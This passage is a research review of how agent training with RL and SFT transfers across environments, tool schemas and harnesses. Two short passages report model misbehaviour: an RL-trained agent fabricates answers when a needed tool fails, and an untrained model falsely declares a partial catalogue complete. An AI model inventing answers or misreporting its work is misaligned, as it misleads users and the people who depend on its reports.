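The largest gain came from training in SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box and then picked from irrelevant products. The trained model searched for the key details and chose the right item. Writing good search queries helps in both environments, so it looks like one of Thorndike's identical elements.

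Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, partly because SearchQA had less room to improve. Even direct training there added only 15 points. Transfer was also weaker as a share of the gain from direct training, at 14% compared with 32% from SearchQA to WebShop. SearchQA may demand more skill at refining a query that has failed. In another example, the model trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific and recovered from a bad start, while the one trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search.

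### When practice does harm

Training in BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Of the five environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list, became worse at multi-step reasoning, and then failed to produce valid actions in environments that don't provide a list.

Their results for the smaller model are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The 3B model was trained with the same lists, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

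A student project at Stanford also casts doubt on it. The students trained one copy of the 3B model in BabyAI with the list at every turn, and another with only a few examples of the correct format. Both copies gained about 5 points in BabyAI, but neither improved on the untrained model's 1.3% in ALFWorld. When the students removed the list from BabyAI, the copy trained with it scored 27%, down from 32% but well above the untrained model's 19%, so it had learned more than how to choose from a list.

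This evidence is modest because it comes from a course project with one full training run per condition. The gain in BabyAI was a fifth of what Xi and colleagues found with the same model, and a score of 1.3% in ALFWorld could hardly fall. The students also didn't test the 7B model or WebShop, so they didn't try to reproduce the large loss. They propose that the model had learned to act on the nearest plausible object, which is a good strategy in BabyAI. In one ALFWorld game, the trained model had to heat an apple, found none in the fridge and took a potato instead. But the untrained model failed just as often, so this example doesn't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake.

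### One environment after another

Harm from one round of training matters less if a second round can undo it. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. After BabyAI training had damaged the model's performance in WebShop, training in WebShop raised its score there to 83.6, 2.9 points below that of a model trained only in WebShop. BabyAI training did almost no harm when the model had already trained in WebShop, and the WebShop score stayed at 86.4.

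Across the 20 pairs, the second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by an average of 2 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. These losses are mild compared with the rapid forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found in a small neural network.

However, training in the first environment did not raise the model's final score in the second. Xi and colleagues' detailed results show lower final scores in 15 of the 20 pairs than when the model trained only in the second environment, although they say the scores match or exceed that baseline. The average difference was −2.3 points, and the largest was in BabyAI, where the model scored 75.6 after training in ALFWorld first and 88.8 without it. Earlier training could still have made learning faster without raising the final score, which is why Taylor and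 Stone measure speed and final performance separately.

Training in a second environment added very little, on average, to performance in new ones. After two rounds of training, scores in the three remaining environments were on average 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after one round. Some combinations did well, however. ALFWorld followed by SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than either did alone. The order also mattered, since BabyAI followed by SearchQA left the TextCraft score 16 points higher than the reverse order did. Xi and colleagues suggest that going from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works like a curriculum that starts with easy material.

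### Four environments and mostly losses

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports performance losses almost everywhere. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle where the player must push a box onto a target without getting it stuck.

At first, the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so training could hardly have lowered its success rates there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They gave the first a short course of RL in WebShop, and the second SFT on expert transcripts from ScienceWorld and a smaller amount of model-generated data from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each model by RL in one environment at a time, repeating every experiment with three random seeds. The table shows the changes in the second model's success rate, in points.

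| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Mean change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.9 | | −5.1 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −1.9 | −4.3 | | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | +20.2 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | | −2.2 |

After the model trained in one environment, all 12 of its scores in other environments fell. It gained an average of 36 points in the environment where it trained and lost an average of 4.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of −12%. With the first starting model, four of six scores in other environments fell, and the WebShop score dropped by 19 points after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban.

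Liu and colleagues propose two properties to explain why training in some environments did more harm than training in others. The first is how much information the agent must process at each step, which they estimate from the number of characters in the text it receives. This averaged 1,572 in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three. The second is how much planning a task requires, which they estimate from the number of steps the agent takes, counting each failure as the maximum of 50. This averaged 34 in WebShop and between 42 and 44 in the others. ScienceWorld and Sokoban scored fairly high on both measures, and training in them did the least harm.

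On this view, a training environment's realism matters less than it might seem. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve moving between rooms and handling objects, while Sokoban is an abstract grid puzzle. Yet the model's ScienceWorld score, which was 18.0 before either kind of training, was 13.0 after training in Sokoban and 10.0 after training in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalization from Sokoban, but both kinds of training lowered the score.

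Four environments are too few to establish two predictors, especially when the researchers chose the predictors after seeing the results. The planning measure is nearly the same for ALFWorld (42.0 steps) and Sokoban (44.0). ALFWorld training also produced by far the largest gain in its own environment, so the extra harm could be a side effect of learning more.

Liu and colleagues tested this last possibility by training twice as long in Sokoban, until the gain there exceeded the gain from ALFWorld training. The average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points after ALFWorld training, so learning more doesn't fully explain the difference. But the ScienceWorld score fell to 9.7 with the longer training, slightly below its level after ALFWorld training, so Sokoban no longer had an advantage there.

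### What made the losses smaller

If richer observations reduce harm, adding irrelevant text to an environment should help. In about half of the agent's training attempts, Liu and colleagues inserted sentences about unneeded objects into ALFWorld, advertisements into WebShop and unreachable objects into Sokoban. They did not change the goals, actions or rewards.

Adding distracting text improved 11 of 15 scores in other environments and reduced the average loss from 6.8 points to 4.0. The best result was in ALFWorld after WebShop training, where the second model scored 25.8 instead of 17.0. This was the only one of the 15 scores to exceed the starting model's.

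Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that rich observations matter. But the added text was random, so it made the training observations more varied as well as longer, and Cobbe and colleagues' game experiments suggest that variety alone can help. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would separate the effect of length from that of variety.

Earlier SFT that included WebShop helped protect a model's WebShop skill during later training, but its Sokoban skill became easier to lose. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 in the first starting model, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in the second, whose SFT had included WebShop. The SFT data didn't include Sokoban, and training in WebShop left the first model's Sokoban score at about 13 but lowered the second model's from 14.1 to 9.0. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples in the SFT data weren't selected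 for success, so exposure to an environment may be enough to offer some protection. Similarly, in Xi and colleagues' study, training in BabyAI harmed WebShop performance only when the model had not yet practised in WebShop.

Removing explicit reasoning made transfer worse in most cases. Liu and colleagues had some models act without first reasoning in text, during both training and testing. After ALFWorld training, the second model scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without it. Reasoning didn't always help in the training environment. In Sokoban, for example, the same model gained 36 points with reasoning and 61 without it. The researchers conclude that reasoning keeps a model from relying on shortcuts that work in only one environment. However, they compare these scores with those of a starting model that reasons. If the starting model also did badly in WebShop without reasoning,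 part of the 29.5-point difference existed before RL.

### Why do the studies disagree?

One study found mostly gains and the other mostly losses, but the choice of environments can't fully explain the difference, because both tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop. Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by about 6 points in both of Xi and colleagues' models, but lowered them by 8 and 19 points in the two models that Liu and colleagues used. Training in WebShop raised ALFWorld scores by 10 points in Xi's smaller model, but lowered them by 2 points in the larger one and by 5 and 15 points in Liu's models.

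The starting models are a more likely cause. Xi and colleagues used general models that had not been specially prepared for these environments, so training in any environment might have taught them the basics of working in a loop. Both of Liu's models had already been trained in WebShop, and the second had also been trained in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. They may have had fewer basics left to learn and more to lose in recently acquired skills. This doesn't easily explain the losses in Sokoban, where neither model had trained, although the earlier SFT may have weakened the second model's ability there.

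The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues listed the permitted actions in all four environments, so their agents had less to gain from learning to produce valid actions unaided. Reliance on these lists is unlikely to have caused the losses, because the agents still had them in the new environment. Scoring may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes, while the other study used graded rewards in WebShop and BabyAI. Under a graded reward, an agent could raise its score by buying a shirt in the right size but the wrong colour, without completing the task.

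Running the same experiment on both kinds of starting model, with and without lists of actions, would show which of these differences matters. But the effect was roughly the same size across the studies. In most conditions, scores in other environments changed by a few points on average, compared with gains of 35 to 50 points in the training environment.

### From office work to code

Both studies used small models and, apart from a few longer sequences of environments, trained them in only one or two environments at a time. Companies train larger models on many kinds of work, and some evidence suggests that this broader training transfers better.

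Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks with MCP tools. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, browsers and terminals, but no software engineering. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 successful transcripts from another model, Kimi K2.6, and then reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

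| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

Scores on the five outside benchmarks rose by an average of 5.4 points. Dividing this by the gain on new office tasks gives a transfer ratio of about 0.3, which is a rough figure because there were only 40 of these tasks. Toolathlon is not a fully independent test, because the training reused some of its servers and tool schemas.

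SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of problems from real software projects, is a stronger test of transfer. With 731 tasks, a gain of 5.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. After training, the model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. It also showed a habit of checking its office work. In one task involving a library catalogue, the original model made a partial file of 44 books, read the same file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors.

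*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the transfer: the training made the model more reliable at using what it had already learned in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text. The model couldn't have learned the conventions of particular software projects from office tasks. If so, it got better at expressing and organizing skills it already had, more than it carried a new skill over from office work.

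Mehta and colleagues did not test SFT and RL separately, so the experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible. The model may have picked up its careful habits by imitating Kimi K2.6 during SFT. The RL also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, which could have encouraged persistence. The researchers did only one full training run, and they work for Surge AI, which made the tasks. Second and third passes through the 363 tasks eventually made the model worse, so a wider range of tasks might help more than further practice on the same ones.

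Surge AI researchers found larger gains when training and testing both involved software. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code by RL alone on 1,700 tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks, two of which used harnesses that were not part of the training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where the agent may work for hours on a complete system, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

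For the tasks that asked for changes to existing software, the reward was

*R* = *g* × (new checks passed ÷ all new checks),

where *g* is 1 if all the tests of existing behaviour still pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes 3 of 12 new checks earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks an existing feature earns nothing. This rewards partial progress without letting the agent trade old features for new ones.

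The training seems to have improved the model's ability to finish work more than its knowledge of software. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, the median failed attempt before training still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Mehta and colleagues chose such examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples don't show how common each change was.

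*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also reports that large-scale RL on coding agents improved a model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Together with the office study, this suggests that larger models can transfer ways of working between fields that share few facts or procedures. Model size may not be the cause, since these projects also used more varied tasks and different training methods.

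### Learning what actions do

A model might also learn more from each environment if training taught it what its actions cause, as well as which actions earn a reward. RL already produces the necessary data, because each attempt records what the environment returned after every action. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, used these records to train the same model to predict the next observation:

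total loss = RL loss + λ × prediction loss

The weight λ is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward to the maximum, so prediction counts less as the agent succeeds more. The method uses only the steps where the agent was least certain what to do and limits the influence of unpredictable details, such as random product codes.

With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the addition raised a 7B model's success rate from 77.6% to 80.6% in ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 70.5% in WebShop. A 1.5B model gained about 8 points in each. Both models were tested in the environments used for training, so these results don't show whether the benefit transfers. The models may have learned facts useful only in one environment, such as how WebShop responds to a click, or they may have learned to anticipate the result of an action before taking it, which could help anywhere. Testing them in an environment they had not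 trained in would help distinguish these explanations.

### Thousands of generated environments

Cobbe and colleagues' agents had to train on thousands of game levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Building that many environments by hand would be slow and expensive, so developers now use models to build them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that reports on several leading models describe synthetic data as central to RL for agents, but that the developers don't release this data or explain in detail how they made it.

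*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives one of the fuller accounts of how an agent can build environments and tasks. Starting from a category such as trip planning, the agent gathers data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for using it. It then creates a simple task, a solution that can access the data only through those tools, and a program that checks the answer. The agent makes the task harder in stages, adding tools when it needs them. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A suitable plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check.

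DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. After training, the model completed 45.9% of the tasks in MCP-Universe and 35.2% of those in Toolathlon. DeepSeek treats such scores as evidence of generalization, because the RL had not included the benchmarks' tools or environments. But showing how much the training added would require comparing these scores with the model's scores before RL. The generated environments also supplied only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 RL tasks for agents, and most of the rest involved search or coding.

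Other projects report gains from generated environments. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 6,800 environments with 73,883 simulated tools. Training Qwen3 models on transcripts from these environments improved results on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real APIs. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 environments with their own databases, built for RL with MCP tools.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) uses a larger set of 10,159 environments made from real software projects. In each, the agent must build a complete program from a written specification. Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score by 22.6 points on NL2Repo-Bench, which sets similar tasks, and by an average of 8.5 points across five benchmarks. If NL2Repo-Bench is one of the five, the other four rose by only about 5 points on average, so even with thousands of environments the gain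 is smaller on tests less like the training. The quality of the environments also mattered, as the average gain was only 6.4 points without a step that used feedback to improve them.

These gains don't isolate the effect of variety. A direct test would give two models 10,000 attempts each, one across ten environments and the other across a thousand, then compare them in environments neither had seen. The pairs of environments that Xi and colleagues tested come closest, but going from one environment to two adds very little variety.

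Developers can also reduce the need for distant transfer by training on tasks that resemble their users' work. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now builds environments from failures its employees report and from coding sessions by employees and outside partners, favouring complex tasks and those the model did badly on. A model trained this way may do well in a customer's software because it has practised on something similar, even if its skills transfer no further than before.

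## Can training free an agent from one interface?

An agent can practise exactly the work its users need and still learn to do it only with the tool names, formats and harness it trained with. Developers can try to prevent this by varying the interface during training. How well that works depends partly on what the agent learns to rely on.

### Names, descriptions and the order of calls

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. One tool finds a place's name from its phone number and another finds its coordinates from its name, so locating a place from its phone number takes two calls. The researchers replaced the names and phone numbers with random ones and used different places for training and testing, so the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained one copy with SFT and another with RL until both got nearly everything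 right with the original tools. Then they changed the tools in ways that neither copy had encountered in training.

| Change | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random tool names, such as `Tool_2A3D` | Large loss | Smaller loss |
| A familiar tool's description now forbids using it | Often calls it anyway | More often obeys |
| A reply says the tool is obsolete and names another | Often continues as if the call had worked | Switches tools |
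| A price tool uses a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | Tends to return to 0.5 | More often uses 0.1 |
| The order in which tools depend on each other is reversed | Large loss | Large loss |
| The key `arguments` becomes `args`, or results arrive as Markdown | Little loss | Little loss |

The SFT copy behaved much as the habit view of tool competence predicts, while the RL copy followed the documentation more closely. But neither could handle a reversal in the order of tool calls. In the bottle shop, such a reversal would mean that `get_order` now required a code that only `get_product` returns. Both copies often followed the old order even though the documentation stated the new one.

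Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model inattentive because every call in its example transcripts succeeds, so the model never sees a reply that should change its plan. In RL, ignoring an error usually means losing the reward. This is plausible, but the training settings also differed. RL used a learning rate thirty times smaller than SFT's and ran for 280 steps instead of 800, so the RL copy may have kept more of the original model's ability to read descriptions.

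RL had a weakness of its own. When a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute, the SFT copy tended to answer as if the error message were a normal result. The RL copy usually recognized that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. Its reward was

*R* = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format score,

and every training question had an answer. Refusing could never earn the 0.8, so the model had no reason to learn when to give up.

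### Disturbing the transcripts

To fix the SFT copy's problems, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of its training transcripts in three ways. To some, they added an unexpected reply, such as a message redirecting the agent to another tool, followed by a suitable correction. Others ended with the agent refusing to answer after an error it could not work around. In the remaining altered transcripts, a language model had reworded the tools' names and descriptions.

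The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with tasks that used the original tools. The last column gives the percentage of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused.

| Training | Forbidden tool | Redirected call | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| SFT, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3% |
| SFT, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
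| 800 steps, unexpected replies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| 800 steps, impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| 800 steps, reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| 800 steps, all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

After training with all three disturbances, the loss from forbidding a familiar tool fell from 50.4 points to 4.1. Each disturbance mostly repaired the failure it resembled. For example, practice with unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss from redirected calls but taught the model almost nothing about refusing. The tests for redirected calls and refusals were therefore close to the training. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without using the test variations, but they designed the three types after seeing how the SFT copy failed.

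The table also complicates the paper's conclusion that models become less robust the longer they train. Ordinary SFT did most of the damage in the first 200 steps, and the losses were smaller at 800. Some of the early damage may also come from measuring losses against a rising baseline, since a model that gets few answers right with the original tools has little accuracy to lose. The baseline matters even more for the early results with disturbed transcripts. After 200 steps, accuracy with a forbidden tool was 28.6 points above the baseline, so the baseline can't have been higher than about 71%.

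### Practice on one schema or seven

The tools in Beijing changed in both function and appearance. Liu and colleagues' nine operators rewrite a schema without changing the possible actions, so their training test varied only the form. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original schema throughout or a rotation of seven schemas that included the first five in the table. Changes are in points, averaged over three training runs.

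| Schema | Before | SFT, original | SFT, seven | RL, original | RL, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Merged by class | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| No descriptions | 78% | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |

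The difficult schemas remained difficult after more training on the original one, whichever training method the researchers used. After RL on the original schema, the model completed 30% of the tasks with transactions and 13% of those with schema discovery. After RL on all seven schemas, it completed 62% and 75%. A company that trains an agent only on its own schema can therefore expect better scores on that schema, but not much improvement when a customer organizes the same tools differently.

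SFT on seven schemas also produced large gains on some schemas, but the model lost 8 points on the original schema and 10 when the descriptions were missing. RL improved its score on every schema in the table. The losses from SFT are hard to estimate because its results varied so much. Across four runs on the seven schemas, success with the original schema ranged from 42% to 84%.

The wording of the training examples explains some of the damage. The training requests came from short templates, while the test requests were long and conversational. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote the training requests in a conversational style and left the correct calls unchanged. With 500 examples, average success in new domains rose from 45% to 68%. RL used the same templated requests as the main SFT runs without comparable harm, so it seems less likely to tie a model to the style of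 its training data.

However, RL worked well only when it was allowed to change the model a great deal. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. On an earlier mixture of six schemas, success with schema discovery reached 75% after RL without this penalty, but only 25% with a small one. RL could also do harm when the training was narrow. Training only on transactions, without the penalty, lowered success with reference resolution from 77% to 63%.

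Much of the improvement carried over to domains left out of training. In four such domains, including calendars and robot vacuums, agents trained with RL kept 65% of their gain with transactions and 71% with schema discovery. Agents trained with SFT kept 43% and 67%.

RL doesn't always beat SFT. In another study by the same team, which used generated airline tasks for training, SFT scored 40 points higher than RL on new tasks from the same generator but 10 points lower on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The SFT model may have learned more about how the generator built its tasks and less that was useful with another airline.

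### Eighteen harnesses out of 243

A schema is only one part of a harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied five parts at once. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote two alternatives to each part of a basic harness.

| Part | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Direct | Set inside a fictional product | Told as a story with a role |
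| Tools | Ordinary names | Similar names, plus decoys that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus decoys |
| Results | Plain | Surrounded by server details | Surrounded by tagged technical details |
| Memory | Full history | Summary and the last five turns | Summary in a file and the last three turns |
| Procedure | Free | Plan first | Plan first and check progress every three steps |

Five parts with three versions each give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers wanted a small training set in which every version of one part appeared equally often with every version of each other part. Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 pairings, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of 9. By a standard result in experimental design, the set also needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, with each pairing appearing twice.

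Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with RL on general office and computer tasks, either in the basic harness or across the 18 combinations. They then tested both in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, which was not used in training. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks. PPO, like GRPO, is a common RL algorithm.

| Model and algorithm | Training | New combinations | Claude Code |
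|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | One harness | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | One harness | 35.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 18 harnesses | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO | One harness | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO | 18 harnesses | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, PPO | One harness | 36.3 | 36.4 |
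| Qwen3-30B-A3B, PPO | 18 harnesses | 41.1 | 42.6 |

Training in one harness helped everywhere, so only part of what the models learned was tied to that harness. On one of the benchmarks, the larger model trained with GRPO in the basic harness scored 59.8 there and 48.1 in the new combinations. The same model trained across 18 harnesses did almost as well in the basic harness, at 59.6, and scored 58.6 in the new combinations, so the changes barely affected it.

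The choice of harnesses mattered more than their number. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on the two benchmarks used for this comparison.

| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| Three, covering every version | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
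| 18 at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18 balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Training on three well-chosen harnesses worked about as well as training on 18 random ones. Training on all 243 harnesses for the same number of steps worked less well than training on a balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations.

The benefit in Claude Code may depend less on variety than the main comparison suggests, because the basic harness was a poor place to train. When Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three other single harnesses, its average score in Claude Code ranged from 32.7 to 36.1, compared with 28.6 after the basic harness and 37.2 after all 18. The best of the three included decoy tools, shortened histories and regular progress checks. Training in that one demanding harness gave most of the benefit in Claude Code, but the model trained in all 18 still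 scored 5 points higher in the new combinations.

They also trained models in OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code. Here SFT transferred slightly better than RL, with the smaller model averaging 35.1 after SFT and 33.4 after RL. RL had transferred better with the Beijing tools, so it doesn't always make a model less dependent on its training harness.

### Using other harnesses only where the usual one fails

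Training an agent in several harnesses leaves less time to practice in the one it will mostly use. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has a small drawback and presents a way to avoid it. The method starts with one harness and uses a model to write 19 variants, each meant to fix certain failures. During training, the agent attempts every task eight times in the original harness. If all eight attempts fail, several language models vote on which eight variants look most promising, and the agent tries the task once in each.

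GRPO explains why this might help. It gives each attempt the score

*a* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

and makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. One success in another harness gives it something to imitate. With Harness-S, 79% of the groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 65% in ordinary GRPO and 71% when the agent got eight extra attempts in the original harness.

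The table shows average success for Qwen3.5-4B on tasks involving everyday apps (AppWorld), software (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench). All the tests used the original harness.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO in the original harness | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| The same, with extra attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
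| Half of the attempts in Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Four variants always in the mix | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Fixed mixtures lowered success on AppWorld and DBBench by 1 to 2 points and raised it slightly on SWE-Gym. The pattern was the same for a 9-billion-parameter model, so the drop is probably real, although Bai and colleagues found almost none. They trained for much longer, with 300 steps on a pool of 13,500 tasks, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 40 steps and had 320 training tasks on AppWorld. A model trained so briefly may do worse when half of its training goes to other interfaces.

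The variants in Harness-S give the agent advice, whereas many of the 243 harnesses only present the same information in another form. One variant includes a reminder to read every page of a list before answering, and another includes an instruction to save a step for submitting the answer. The model may therefore have learned good working habits from this advice more than it learned to ignore the interface. After training, it needed the variants less. Choosing the most promising harness for each AppWorld task raised success over the original harness by 13.5 points before training and by 4.6 points afterwards.

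Commercial developers also vary the harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained its coding model, and identifies three ways a model can overfit to a harness. It may write calls that another harness can't parse. It may depend on seeing its history in a particular order. Or it may rely on prompts from the harness for when to reflect and when to stop, and fail to plan without them.

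To fix this, they randomized tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts, and added realistic problems such as missing software, failed commands and truncated output. They ran RL in one very simple harness and several complex ones, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. They put more weight on varying the right things than on the number of harnesses, which is consistent with the comparison of 18 harnesses with 243.

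The Kuaishou results don't show how well this worked. The finished model scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2%, but both ran in Claude Code, where the Kuaishou model had trained. The three kinds of overfitting are a useful diagnosis from the developer, but Huang and colleagues don't report how common each kind is or how much randomization reduced it.

### A general skill or more cases covered?

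Training on many interfaces might teach an agent to follow whatever interface description it gets. It might also just give the agent practice with more interfaces, in which case the gains should be limited to similar ones. Most of the successes so far are consistent with both explanations. In the test of 18 new harness combinations, for example, every part had appeared in training.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues provides the best evidence for the narrower account. They trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on a somewhat different set of seven schema changes, then tested it on changes they had left out of training.

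| Tested on | Change in success, points |
|---|---|
| The seven practised changes | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of a practised change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of practised changes | +8.8 |
| New ways of splitting and grouping tools | −2.4 |
| New structures organized by class of tool | +1.2 |

The loss of 2.4 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model already had almost no trouble with one of the two schemas it is based on, so training could improve little there. The last row is stronger evidence because it includes schema discovery, where the untrained model had a lot of room to improve.

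The gains also shrank on public benchmarks. After RL on seven schemas, scores rose by an average of 3 points when the benchmarks' tools were rewritten in those schemas and by 0.3 points when they were rewritten in others. The trained model could follow the rewritten schemas on 97% to 99% of simple one-step instructions, so it had learned to write the calls, but it had learned much less about completing real tasks with them.

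However, training on a single procedure sometimes helped with quite different ones. SFT on transactions alone raised Qwen3-4B's success with schema discovery from 7% to 35%, and with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, without any training examples of either. Transactions and schema discovery both require the agent to use something an earlier call returned. Merged tools don't, but the familiar tool names no longer work with either merged tools or transactions, so the model may have learned to stop assuming they do.

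Further runs suggest how RL might teach this. Liu and colleagues used RL to train the model on transactions, with a small penalty for changing too much. Success with schema discovery reached 49% when the environment rejected invalid calls, with or without an explanation. It stayed at 8% when the environment carried out invalid calls, presumably because the model then had no incentive to check the schema. But each figure comes from one run, and another run that kept the rejections and changed only the reward reached just 11%.

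The Beijing experiment also supports the broader account. Training on examples with reworded tool names and descriptions cut the loss caused by a reversed order from 28 points to 10.6, even though none of those examples contained a reversed order. This is probably because the model could no longer rely on names and had to read the descriptions, which also stated the new order.

Zhang's team found a similar habit in Harness-S. The trained model looked up an API's documentation before first using it in 68% of its AppWorld runs, compared with 38% after ordinary GRPO. It also did better in Claude Code than the model that had made half of its training attempts there. Skill at the tasks evidently mattered more than familiarity with the harness, though the model still scored lower in Claude Code than in its own harness.

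Varied training therefore seems to teach the modest general skill of checking the current description before acting on an old assumption. This helps most when the agent already knows how to do what the description requires. It helps less reliably with an unfamiliar procedure, which may be why the mixture of seven changes did so little for schema discovery even though it included transactions. Each change also made up only about a seventh of the mixture's 2,000 examples, and SFT results vary widely between runs, so the two findings may not conflict.

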